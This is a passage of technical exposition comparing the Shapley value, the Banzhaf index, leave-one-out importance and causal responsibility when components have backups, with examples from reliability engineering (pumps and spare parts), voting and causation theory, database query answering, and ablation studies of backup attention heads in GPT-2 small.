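- Scores add up when the records of one outcome class are split into two parts and each part is compared with the other class.
- A feature's score stays the same if another member of its group leaves to form a group alone.
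- A feature that is alone in its group has the same score as it would without any groups, in the data that keep only the records where the other groups are consistent.

The fourth axiom limits what the measure can do about redundancy. If leaving the group makes no difference, then grouping ten copies does not change their scores, and in a complete table each still scores $1/2^9$ when any one suffices. Grouping instead changes the scores of the features outside the group. In the earlier example with two overlapping variables, copying variable 1 cut the Banzhaf score of variable 2 from 0.75 to 0.625 bits. Grouping the two copies restores it to 0.75, because they now count as one, but the copies keep their reduced scores of 0.375.

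Exact copies do even worse on real data. No two records can differ in one copy and agree in the other, so the measure has no changes to count and gives both copies zero, whether or not they are grouped. For exact copies it therefore behaves like leave-one-out importance. Its link to the Banzhaf index holds only when the data contain every combination of values, which redundancy rules out.

Davila-Pena and colleagues give an example with 20 COVID-19 patients from Galicia, five yes/no features and an outcome of severe illness. Without groups, the counts for age, dementia, respiratory disease, cancer and diabetes are 4, 4, 14, 2 and 6. Age and dementia are associated, and grouping them changes only the count for diabetes, which drops from 6 to 2 and from second place to joint last. Davila-Pena and colleagues suggest that age and dementia together may account for more of the outcome. A simpler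 explanation is that the grouped count leaves out the four patients who were old without dementia or young with it, and those patients accounted for the whole drop. They were real patients, not impossible records. Whether to group the two features also depends on the significance threshold, since a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.025.

A larger test used 17,565 records of front-seat occupants in US car crashes, with death as the outcome. It compared three classifiers and three ways of grouping ten features. High speed and a frontal collision were the two most influential features in every combination, so the top ranks are stable, but nobody knows the true influences, so the test can't show that these ranks are correct. Airbag activation scored zero in every combination. The data have two other columns about airbags, and if these nearly determine activation, few or no records differ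 in activation alone, so its score would be close to zero even if airbags saved many lives.

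## Causal influence and responsibility when a backup exists

Most people would consider an airbag important even though it does nothing on almost every journey. Reliability engineers, who study how machines with many parts fail, meet a similar problem when a part has a spare. Removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out importance is zero for both. In the late 1960s Zygmunt Birnbaum devised a measure that avoids this problem and turns out to be the Banzhaf index. In 1975 Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan devised another, which turns out to be the Shapley value.

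### Spare parts

Birnbaum measured how much a system's reliability improves when one of its parts becomes more reliable. Suppose each part $j$ works with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, and let $h$ be the probability that the system works. The Birnbaum importance of part $i$ is the slope of $h$ with respect to $p_i$. Because $h$ is linear in each probability, the slope is the difference between the system's reliability when $i$ certainly works and when it certainly fails:

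$$B_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i} = h\big|_{p_i=1} - h\big|_{p_i=0}.$$

In a monotone system this is the probability that part $i$ is critical, meaning that the system works if $i$ works and fails if $i$ fails. Designers often don't know how reliable the parts will be. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes a structural version for that case, which sets every probability to 1/2. This version is the Banzhaf index, the probability of a swing when a fair coin decides whether each other part works. Wolfram's documentation for *StructuralImportance* lists "Banzhaf power index" as another name for it.

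Barlow and Proschan considered a system without repairs, whose parts fail one after another until the system stops. They defined a part's importance as the probability that its failure stops the system. If the lifetimes are independent and identically distributed, every order of failure is equally likely. Part $i$ stops the system if the parts that outlast it could keep the system running with $i$ but not without it. Reversing the order of failure gives an order of arrival in which those longer-lived parts come before $i$. The probability that $i$ stops the system is therefore its expected marginal contribution in a random order, which is its Shapley value. *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) shows that the index can differ from the Shapley value when lifetimes are dependent, although it still adds up to 1 across the parts.

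The curve $g_i(t)$ gives the chance that part $i$ is critical when each other part works with probability $t$. As the parts age, $t$ falls from 1, when all of them work, towards 0. The value of $t$ when $i$ fails is uniformly distributed, whatever the lifetime distribution, so the average of $g_i(t)$ at that moment is the area under the curve, which is the Shapley value. The Shapley value therefore averages a part's importance over the whole life of an unrepaired system, while the Banzhaf index measures its importance at the age when each part has an even chance of having failed.

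Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) pointed out the connection between the engineers' measures and the game theorists' in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They believed nobody had noticed it before, although the game theory work was up to twenty years older.

### Two pumps

Suppose two identical pumps supply a cooling system and either can do so alone. Pump 1 is critical when pump 2 is down. Its Banzhaf index is 1/2, the probability that it is critical if pump 2 works half the time. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, because if two new pumps run without repair until both fail, each is equally likely to fail last. But if repairs keep pump 2 working 99% of the time, pump 1 is critical only 1% of the time, and both indices overstate its influence by a factor of 50.

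Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip split this kind of probability according to whether someone might make a part work or break it. The chance that both pumps are down, so that making pump 1 work would restore the flow, is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, which matters to someone choosing which part to upgrade. The chance that pump 1 is working while pump 2 is down, so that breaking pump 1 would stop the flow, is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, which matters to a saboteur. The two chances add up to the 0.01.

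The overstatement grows with the number of spares. In an example from Szajowski and Średnicka, three parts in parallel have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. Their Birnbaum importances are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005, while each has a Banzhaf index of 0.25 and a Shapley value of 0.33. The most reliable part has the highest Birnbaum importance because a part's importance depends on how often the others fail, not on its own reliability. Similarly, if the operators neglect pump 2 until it is down 20% of the time, pump 1's importance rises from 0.01 to 0.2 and pump 2's stays at 0.01.

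When only some parts have spares, the indices can rank the parts correctly and still understate how much they differ in importance. Wolfram's *BarlowProschanImportance* describes a water system with one valve that works with probability 0.99 and two redundant pumps that each work with probability 0.97. The valve is critical with probability 0.9991 and each pump with probability 0.0297, a ratio of 34 to 1. The ratio is 4 to 1 for the Shapley value (2/3 against 1/6) and 3 to 1 for the Banzhaf index (3/4 against 1/4).

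Repair also changes which parts trigger the failures. In an example from Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, a system works if part 3 works or if parts 1 and 2 both work. Without repair, the three parts trigger 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of system failures, which are their Shapley values. Suppose instead that the operators repair every part and that each is down a fraction $q$ of the time. The shares are then

$$\frac{1-q}{4-3q}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{4-3q}, \qquad \frac{2-q}{4-3q}.$$

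These shares are proportional to $g_i(1-q)$, since all parts fail equally often and a part's failure stops the system only when that part is critical. If the parts are down half the time, the shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which are the normalised Banzhaf indices. If they are hardly ever down, the shares are close to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which match neither index.

All these figures assume that parts fail independently. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warn that failures in complex systems such as nuclear power plants often share a cause or follow one another. Suppose each pump is down 1% of the time, and half of that comes from power cuts that stop both. Forcing pump 1 off instead of on at a random moment still makes a difference only 1% of the time. But when pump 1 goes down without intervention, pump 2 is down too in half of the cases. The intervention therefore has an effect of 0.01, while an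 observer comparing times when pump 1 is down with times when it is up would see a difference of 0.5. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that these two quantities agree for every system only if failures are independent. Interventional and conditional scores differ in the same way when inputs are correlated.

Even when failures are independent, a part can matter in different senses. Hellmich (2016), in *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures*, recommends Birnbaum importance for deciding where to spend money on reliability, and the covariance between a part's failure and the system's failure, $p_i(1-p_i)B_i$, for finding the parts that tend to fail when the system does. He shows that the two rankings can be opposite in a system that needs any two of its three parts to work. With reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the Birnbaum importances are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.38, while the covariances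 are 0.0546, 0.0544 and 0.0342. Improving the most reliable part would help the system most, but that part's failures are the least associated with system failure because it so rarely fails.

### When no single cause makes a difference

Lawyers and philosophers often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. This but-for test is leave-one-out importance with a yes/no answer, and it has the same weakness. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, illustrates the weakness with a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No vote passes the test, because changing any one of them would not change the result. If the candidate had won 6–5, all six winning votes would pass, because changing any one of them would reverse the result.

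Philosophers call the 11–0 case overdetermination because it has more causes than the outcome needed. Chockler and Halpern also discuss pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle.

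A test from tort law works better when an outcome is overdetermined. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Any six of the eleven votes are sufficient, and each vote is necessary to any set of six that includes it, so all eleven votes are causes.

If a coalition $S$ is a swing for $i$ in a monotone game, then $S$ with $i$ is sufficient and $S$ alone is not, so $i$ is a necessary element of a sufficient set. When every feature is present, a feature is therefore a NESS cause exactly when it has at least one swing, which is also exactly when its Shapley value and Banzhaf index are positive. *AUDITA* (2026), which develops a way to trace harm in systems of several AI agents, proves a matching result for monotone models, that a factor is a NESS cause if and only if it belongs to some minimal set of factors whose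 reversal would have prevented the outcome. These approaches agree on which factors were causes.

The NESS test does not determine how much of a cause each factor was. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes Braham and van Hees's way of adding degrees. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent's action was a NESS cause of it and the agent believed that some other available action was less likely to be one. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs, so they grade the choice more than the causal contribution. Counting coalitions of factors can also give a degree of causation. A factor's Banzhaf index is the fraction of coalitions containing it that are sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without it. Counting the same coalitions with the Shapley weights gives the factor's Shapley value.

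Engineers face overdetermination when they investigate a breakdown. If the valve and both pumps in the water system are down, repairing any one part does not restore the flow, so no part passes the but-for test. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip describe a less strict measure by J. B. Fussell, which counts a part if it belongs to a minimal set of failed parts sufficient to stop the system. The valve is such a set by itself and the two pumps together are another, so all three parts count.

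### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern grade causes by how close each one came to being decisive. Let $N$ be the smallest number of changes to other factors that would make the outcome depend on this one. The degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

or 0 if the factor is not a cause. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to change sides before one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote nothing has to change first, so each winning voter has a degree of 1.

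The table compares this with the two indices. For the votes, each person who voted for the winner is a feature, and removing a feature changes that person's vote to one against the winner.

| Case | But-for test | Responsibility | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 pumps, either sufficient | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One of 5 causes, any sufficient | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| One voter in an 11–0 win | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 0.246 |
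| One winning voter in a 6–5 win | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 |

When any one of $k$ causes is enough to produce the outcome, each cause's responsibility equals its Shapley value. A cause becomes decisive only after the other $k-1$ are removed, so its responsibility is $1/k$.

The agreement ends when the outcome needs more than one factor. If all $n$ factors are present and the outcome needs $q$ of them, each has a degree of responsibility of $1/(n-q+1)$. With ten factors, each therefore gets 1/10 if any one is enough and 1 if all ten are required. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index each give a factor the same score in both cases.

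Between the 6–5 win and the 11–0 win, a supporter's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/6 and the Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/11, but the Banzhaf index rises from 1/32 to 0.246. An increase is the wrong direction for a description of what these voters did, because every supporter was decisive in the close vote and none was in the landslide. The Banzhaf index rises because it mostly reflects coalitions that contain about half of the supporters. Winning takes six votes, so one more supporter hardly ever matters to a coalition of about three out of six, but can easily matter to one of five or six out of eleven.

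A degree of responsibility describes what happened, but people often have to act before they know what others will do. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility, averaged over the situations that the agent considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

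The Banzhaf index has a similar form but uses the but-for test instead of responsibility. Suppose one of eleven voters votes yes, believing that each of the other ten will toss a fair coin. The expected result of the but-for test is the probability that the others split 5–5, which is 0.246, the Banzhaf index. Expected responsibility is higher, at 0.40, because it also includes partial credit for wider wins (1/2 if six others vote yes, 1/3 if seven do, and so on). The index can therefore serve as a measure of expected causation under one particular belief about the others, but it leaves out the credit that responsibility gives to causes that were not quite decisive.

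Responsibility also has a weakness, because it depends only on the number of changes, not their size or likelihood. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), voter 1 controls 1,000 votes and voter 2 controls one. If voter 1 can split the block, a 500–500 split makes voter 2 decisive. That counts as one change, so voter 2 has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the block has to vote together, voter 2 can never be decisive and scores 0 on responsibility, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

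### Deleting records at random

Database researchers have compared all three measures because users want to know which records produced an answer. *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases* (Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a database of links and the question whether a path leads from $a$ to $b$. Three separate paths do, with one, two and three links. Removing any single link leaves the answer unchanged. Each link has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because breaking every path requires removing one link from each. Salimi and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because the direct link seems to contribute more than a link that is useless without two others.

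A proposed measure called causal effect compares the expected answer when a record is present with the expected answer when it is absent, if each of the other records is deleted with probability 1/2. The remaining columns of the table give the Shapley values and the chance that a link is critical if each link works 99% of the time.

| Link | Responsibility | Causal effect | Shapley | Critical at 99% |
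|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direct link | 0.333 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.00059 |
| Each link of the two-link path | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.133 | 0.00029 |
| Each link of the three-link path | 0.333 | 0.094 | 0.050 | 0.00020 |

Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues prove in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) that causal effect equals the Banzhaf index, because both treat every subset of the other records as equally likely.

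*From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond (2023)* calls these scores much more intuitive than responsibility. They are when links fail by chance, because a longer path is more likely to have a broken link and is therefore a worse backup. But responsibility's equal scores are right if an attacker chooses which links to cut. The attacker must cut one link on each of the three paths, and any link can be one of those cuts. Chockler and Halpern recommend responsibility for this kind of use, since a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive any two simultaneous failures.

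The last column of the table also shows that the size of the direct link's advantage depends on how often links fail. The direct link is 12 times as important as a link in the longest path by the Shapley value, 7 times by the Banzhaf index and only 3 times when links are 99% reliable, though all three measures rank the links in the same order.

Livshits and colleagues prefer the Shapley value. They ask whether a researcher whose papers all have co-authors contributes nothing, since removing that researcher from the database loses no citations. In their example, three co-authors share a paper with eight citations. Each receives 8/3 from the paper under the Shapley value. Under the Banzhaf index, each receives 2, because a co-author adds the eight citations only when both of the others are missing, which has probability 1/4. The three Banzhaf scores therefore add up to six of the eight citations.

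Another result favours the Shapley value for records with many backups. Livshits and colleagues prove that, for any fixed query of a common type, a record's Shapley value is either zero or at least one divided by a polynomial in the size of the database. The Banzhaf index has no such lower bound. It halves with each additional record that can make the answer yes by itself, so a cause can have a score too small to distinguish from zero.

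They also say that no one has yet established the case for using one measure over the other, and they base their preference for the Shapley value on its axioms and wide adoption. Neither is strong evidence about causal influence. Wide adoption shows only that many people use the score, and efficiency, the axiom that sets the Shapley value apart, is about how to divide a total.

### The pump that did the work

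Suppose a main pump runs all day while an identical standby sits idle, ready to start if the main pump stops. The value function is the same for a perfect standby as for an exact copy, so the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are 1/2 for each pump and leave-one-out importance is 0 for each, although the main pump moved all the water. Testing more combinations of pumps can't distinguish the two, because the value function already contains the result of every combination.

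One way to break the tie is to give the pumps different probabilities of being available. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) extends causal effect to any probability distribution over the records, including one with correlations. In one example, either of two records is enough for a yes, and under an uneven distribution the records' scores are 5/12 and 1/2. But each score is just the probability that the other record is absent. The method would therefore distinguish a reliable pump from an unreliable one, but two equally reliable pumps would still tie, whichever of them is running.

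Suppose the standby pump doesn't wear while idle and always starts when the main pump fails. The water then stops exactly when the standby fails, so the extended Barlow–Proschan index of Marichal and Mathonet gives 1 to the standby and 0 to the main pump. The index correctly identifies which pump's failure ended the supply, but the order of failures doesn't show which pump had been providing the water.

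Chockler and Halpern resolve the case of Suzy and Billy with a more detailed model. If a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their model also records whose rock hit the bottle and specifies that Billy's rock can hit only if Suzy's does not. To test Suzy's throw, they hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. Whether the bottle breaks then depends only on whether Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1.

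Billy's throw fails the corresponding test. It would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown, but only because his rock would then have hit. Their definition requires the effect to still occur when the intermediate events are held at their actual values, and his rock did not hit, so his degree of responsibility is 0.

The same step works for the pumps, using a new value function that holds the standby's output at its recorded level of zero. There is then water exactly when the main pump is present, whether or not the standby is. Both indices now give 1 to the main pump and 0 to the standby. As with correlated inputs, the result depends on the value function and is the same for either index.

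This solution requires the analyst to know the mechanism well enough to choose the intermediate variables, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice may not be obvious. The test for Suzy also depends on an odd situation in which she does not throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, misses. If the analyst rules that situation out as unreasonable, her degree of responsibility drops to 1/2, although Billy's stays at 0.

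Equal scores are right for an operator who can afford to keep only one pump, because that operator has no reason to prefer the main pump to the standby. Freezing the standby is appropriate for explaining where today's water came from, but would be dangerous for predicting what happens when the main pump is removed. Researchers who switch off components of a neural network face a similar choice, because other components may take over the function of those switched off.

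### The case for each index

The Banzhaf index is closer in form than the Shapley value to what people usually mean by a causal effect. An experimenter could measure it by tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of the other features, running the system with and without feature $i$, and averaging the difference over many repetitions. Statisticians call this average the main effect of a factor in an experiment that tries every combination. It is in the units of the outcome and requires no assumption about how to divide credit.

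The Banzhaf index gives each feature a 1/2 chance of being present, independently of the others, but few real systems spend their time with half of their parts missing. Nor is 1/2 clearly a neutral choice when nothing is known about availability, because not knowing the probability is different from knowing that it is 1/2 for each feature separately. If all the features share a single unknown probability, with every value equally likely, the result is the Shapley value instead. If the probabilities are known, the analyst can use them, as Azúa and Bertossi do, and the score is still a causal effect but no longer the Banzhaf index.

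Critics can also object that the Banzhaf index makes indispensable information look trivial, since each of ten interchangeable copies scores 0.002. The defence is stronger here, because switching one copy on or off makes almost no difference in that experiment. The mistake is to read the ten individual effects as the effect of the group. Azúa and Bertossi define causal effect for sets of records as well as single ones, and switching all ten copies on or off together has an effect of 1. The landslide vote is harder to defend. An index that rises when a voter stops being decisive cannot measure what that voter's choice did on the day, although it may still describe the voter's prospects beforehand.

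The Shapley value is better suited to sharing out responsibility for a failure after the event. Every breakdown of an unrepaired system has exactly one final failure, so the shares add up to 1 without normalisation, and a part with many spares keeps a visible share. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip compare such measures to the straw that breaks the camel's back. If one of two pumps fails on Monday and the other on Tuesday, Tuesday's failure gets all the credit for the loss of water, although the water would have kept flowing without Monday's failure. Averaging over random orders gives each pump half. This seems fair, but only because each pump is equally likely to fail last, which isn't true when one of them is an idle standby.

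Another objection, which Felsenthal and Machover raise for voting, is that a share indicates little about the size of an effect. The Shapley value is also a probability of being decisive under Straffin's assumption of a shared probability, but this answers the objection only as far as that assumption is sound.

The error in each index as a measure of a copy's real influence depends mostly on whether the copies go missing together. Suppose there are ten copies, any one is enough, and each is missing 10% of the time. A copy then matters only when the other nine are missing. If copies go missing independently, the chance of this is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion, so the Banzhaf index of 0.002 is about two million times too high and the Shapley value of 0.1 is a hundred million times too high. If half of all absences come from an event that removes all ten copies at once, the chance is about 0.05,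 so the Shapley value is too high by a factor of 2 and the Banzhaf index is too low by a factor of 26.

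## Ablation experiments on neural networks with backup components

Researchers often switch off one part of a neural network at a time and measure what changes to find out which parts produce a behaviour. This procedure, called ablation, gives a leave-one-out score, so it understates the importance of any component that has a backup. Language models have many such components. In the best-documented case, switching off the three components that do most of a task barely affects the result.

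### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

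GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information between words. At each position in the text, it weights the current and earlier positions, combines information from them, and adds the result to a running total that later components use. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the task to 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these detect that John appears twice. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, make later heads attend less to the repeated name. The three main name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer and then head), then copy the remaining name to the output.

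Researchers can switch off a head in several ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it is.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main heads at once, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and they labelled the eight with the largest direct influence as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence pattern, for which the intact model's margin is 2.57.

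| Heads removed | Fall in margin, removed together | Sum of falls, removed singly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduces the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. About half of the margin remains, so other heads also favour the right name.

### Where the repair comes from

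The backups account for only about half of the compensation. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the main heads add 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the main heads, the backups add 1.68 and the others 0.39. The backups therefore gain 1.11 and the other heads 1.16, which together make up for most of the lost 2.52.

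*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the gain outside the backups. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have copied. If the main heads stop copying it, these two suppress less, and the margin recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair in this task to these two heads. Both make the main heads look less important in an ablation test, even though neither does the main heads' job.

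Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Repair was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost effect. They also ask whether the layer that was active or the parts that compensated for it should count as responsible, which is much the same problem as with the running pump and its idle standby.

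*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly between words and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Possibly 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. This also appears as redundancy in a value function, although no component is acting as a backup.

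### Conditional co-ablation

If removing a head from the intact model says little about whether it is a backup, the obvious remedy is to remove the main heads first. Gong and colleagues turned this into a score, conditional co-ablation. It needs a set $M$ of main heads that the researcher already knows, and it works as follows for each other head $u$:

1. Remove $u$ from the intact model and record how all the logits change.
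2. Remove the heads in $M$ together and record the new logits.
3. Remove $u$ as well and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

Write $z_A$ for the logits after removing the heads in $A$, and $z_\emptyset$ for those of the intact model. The score is

$$\text{comp}_u(M) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_M - z_{M \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

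The size $\mathcal{E}$ of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over the test sentences. Each word is weighted in the variance by the probability that the intact model gives it. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the model's predictions nor the variance.

The method therefore measures a head's contribution to only two coalitions, one with every other head and one with every other head except the main ones. With 141 candidates, this takes 283 evaluations, not counting the evaluation of the intact model.

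Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example has a main path, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$. Let $q$ be 1 if the main path is present and 0 if not, and let $a_b$ be the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the change in logits that expresses the right answer. With the main path present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the output's slope with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same holds for $n$, which does not appear in the formula, and both heads have an activity of 1. Any score computed for each head from these three facts must rate them equally. Once the main path is gone, removing $b$ eliminates $w$ and removing $n$ still does nothing.

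The proof applies to leave-one-out importance but not to the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, because both give weight to coalitions without the main path. If $w$ counts as one unit of outcome, the bracketed term has the same form as the smoke alarm example with two sensors, so both indices give the backup 1/2 and the irrelevant head 0.

A second result is a formula for the change in the effect of a head $u$. With a single main head $s$, the change is the effect of removing $u$ and $s$ together minus the effects of removing each alone. With several main heads, the change is the sum of the interactions between $u$ and every subset of $M$, including those that involve three or more heads, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

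### How well the score finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could find the eight known backups among the 141 candidate heads. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model and 0.603 for removing heads singly. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the main heads gave 0.758, so just over half of the improvement over single ablation comes from comparing the head's effects before and after that removal. When they calculated the attribution method's scores both before and after the removal and took the difference, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

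Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has errors near the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, as were six of the top 20. The AUC is uncertain because there are only eight known backups, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.885 to 0.986.

The controls are strong evidence that the result depends on which heads are removed first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in output. Removing these sets first gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing. Adding four unrelated heads to the true main set lowered the AUC to 0.74, but using just one of the three main heads still gave 0.94. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation did not create the signal.

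They also tested whether the backup heads compensate for the main heads. After removing the main heads, they froze the eight known backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond, just as the idle pump's output was held at its recorded level. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which raised the measured loss from removing the main heads from 0.28 to 0.85. The loss was 0.90 when they instead froze the method's own top eight heads, and averaged 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

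The benchmark somewhat favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the main heads. To check this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to select a second set of five dormant heads, which attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

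The second test also shows that backups can be detected in the intact model, since the five were found there. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the main heads reaches 0.93 on the original eight, almost as good as conditional co-ablation, and measuring attention to the right name reaches 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first method compares each head with the main heads and the second relies on knowing what a name-mover head does. A backup can therefore be recognised by its resemblance to the main component even if removing it has no effect.

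Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Eight other models were tested on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In all eight, the heads that the method chose did more damage than random heads when removed along with the main set. They did 6.7 times as much damage on average, but heads chosen by the best intact-model attribution method from the first test did 6.9 times as much.

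### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Conditional co-ablation requires a researcher to know the main heads beforehand. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoided this by measuring the margin for all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the same circuit. They repeated this for five samples of sentences, and the whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor.

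They split each head's largest marginal contribution into three parts. The unique part $U$ is the head's smallest marginal contribution. The redundant part $R$ is its contribution alone, when none of the other nine heads is present, minus $U$. The synergistic part $S$ is its largest contribution minus its contribution alone.

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number for each pair of features cannot convey this information. In their main example, the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are 1. Some standard interaction scores give zero for every pair, and others give 1/4 or −1/4, even though the three inputs together determine the outcome. Their split correctly describes each input as purely synergistic.

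The following table applies the split to the simple systems from earlier sections.

| Feature | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every coalition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of 3 copies suffices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| All 3 features required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Majority of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One of 2 copies, with 1 required feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

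The split distinguishes copies from required features, which neither index can do. But it detects redundancy only in features that are useful on their own. In the last row, removing either copy alone causes no loss, yet the redundant part is 0 because a copy contributes nothing without the required feature.

This matters for attention heads because a name-mover head copies the right name only if earlier heads have shifted its attention away from the wrong one. Here are the results for the three main heads and one S-inhibition head.

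| Head | Alone | Smallest ($U$) | Largest | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 (main) | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 (main) | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 (main) | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Head 10.0 has almost no redundant part, although it belongs to the standard example of redundancy in a language model. Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads and labelled six of them as backups. Five of those six also had a larger synergistic part than redundant part.

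The pairwise results are similarly mixed. The clearest redundancy was between head 3.0, which detects repeated words, and head 5.5, which provides the same information by another route. Average synergy was higher than average redundancy for pairs of main heads (0.272 versus 0.165) and pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039), although a table caption describes pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by redundancy.

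The most striking figure is −1.214 for head 9.6, which means that adding this head to some coalition lowers the margin by nearly half of the 2.57 that Gong and colleagues measured for the intact model. This is better evidence of interference between heads than of backup behaviour, which is how Aghilar and colleagues interpret it. Wang and colleagues list 9.6 among the three main heads, and an idle backup should add nothing rather than lower the margin.

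The value function is not monotone, because head 9.6 sometimes contributes negatively. The guarantees for monotone games therefore do not cover this head, and its positive and negative contributions could cancel under either index. Both indices are weighted averages of a head's contributions, so each must lie between the smallest and the largest, which for head 9.6 are −1.21 and 0.19. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 never contribute less than 0.22, so all four must rank above head 9.6 on both indices. The 1,024 margins would give the exact Shapley value and Banzhaf index of every head without running the model again.

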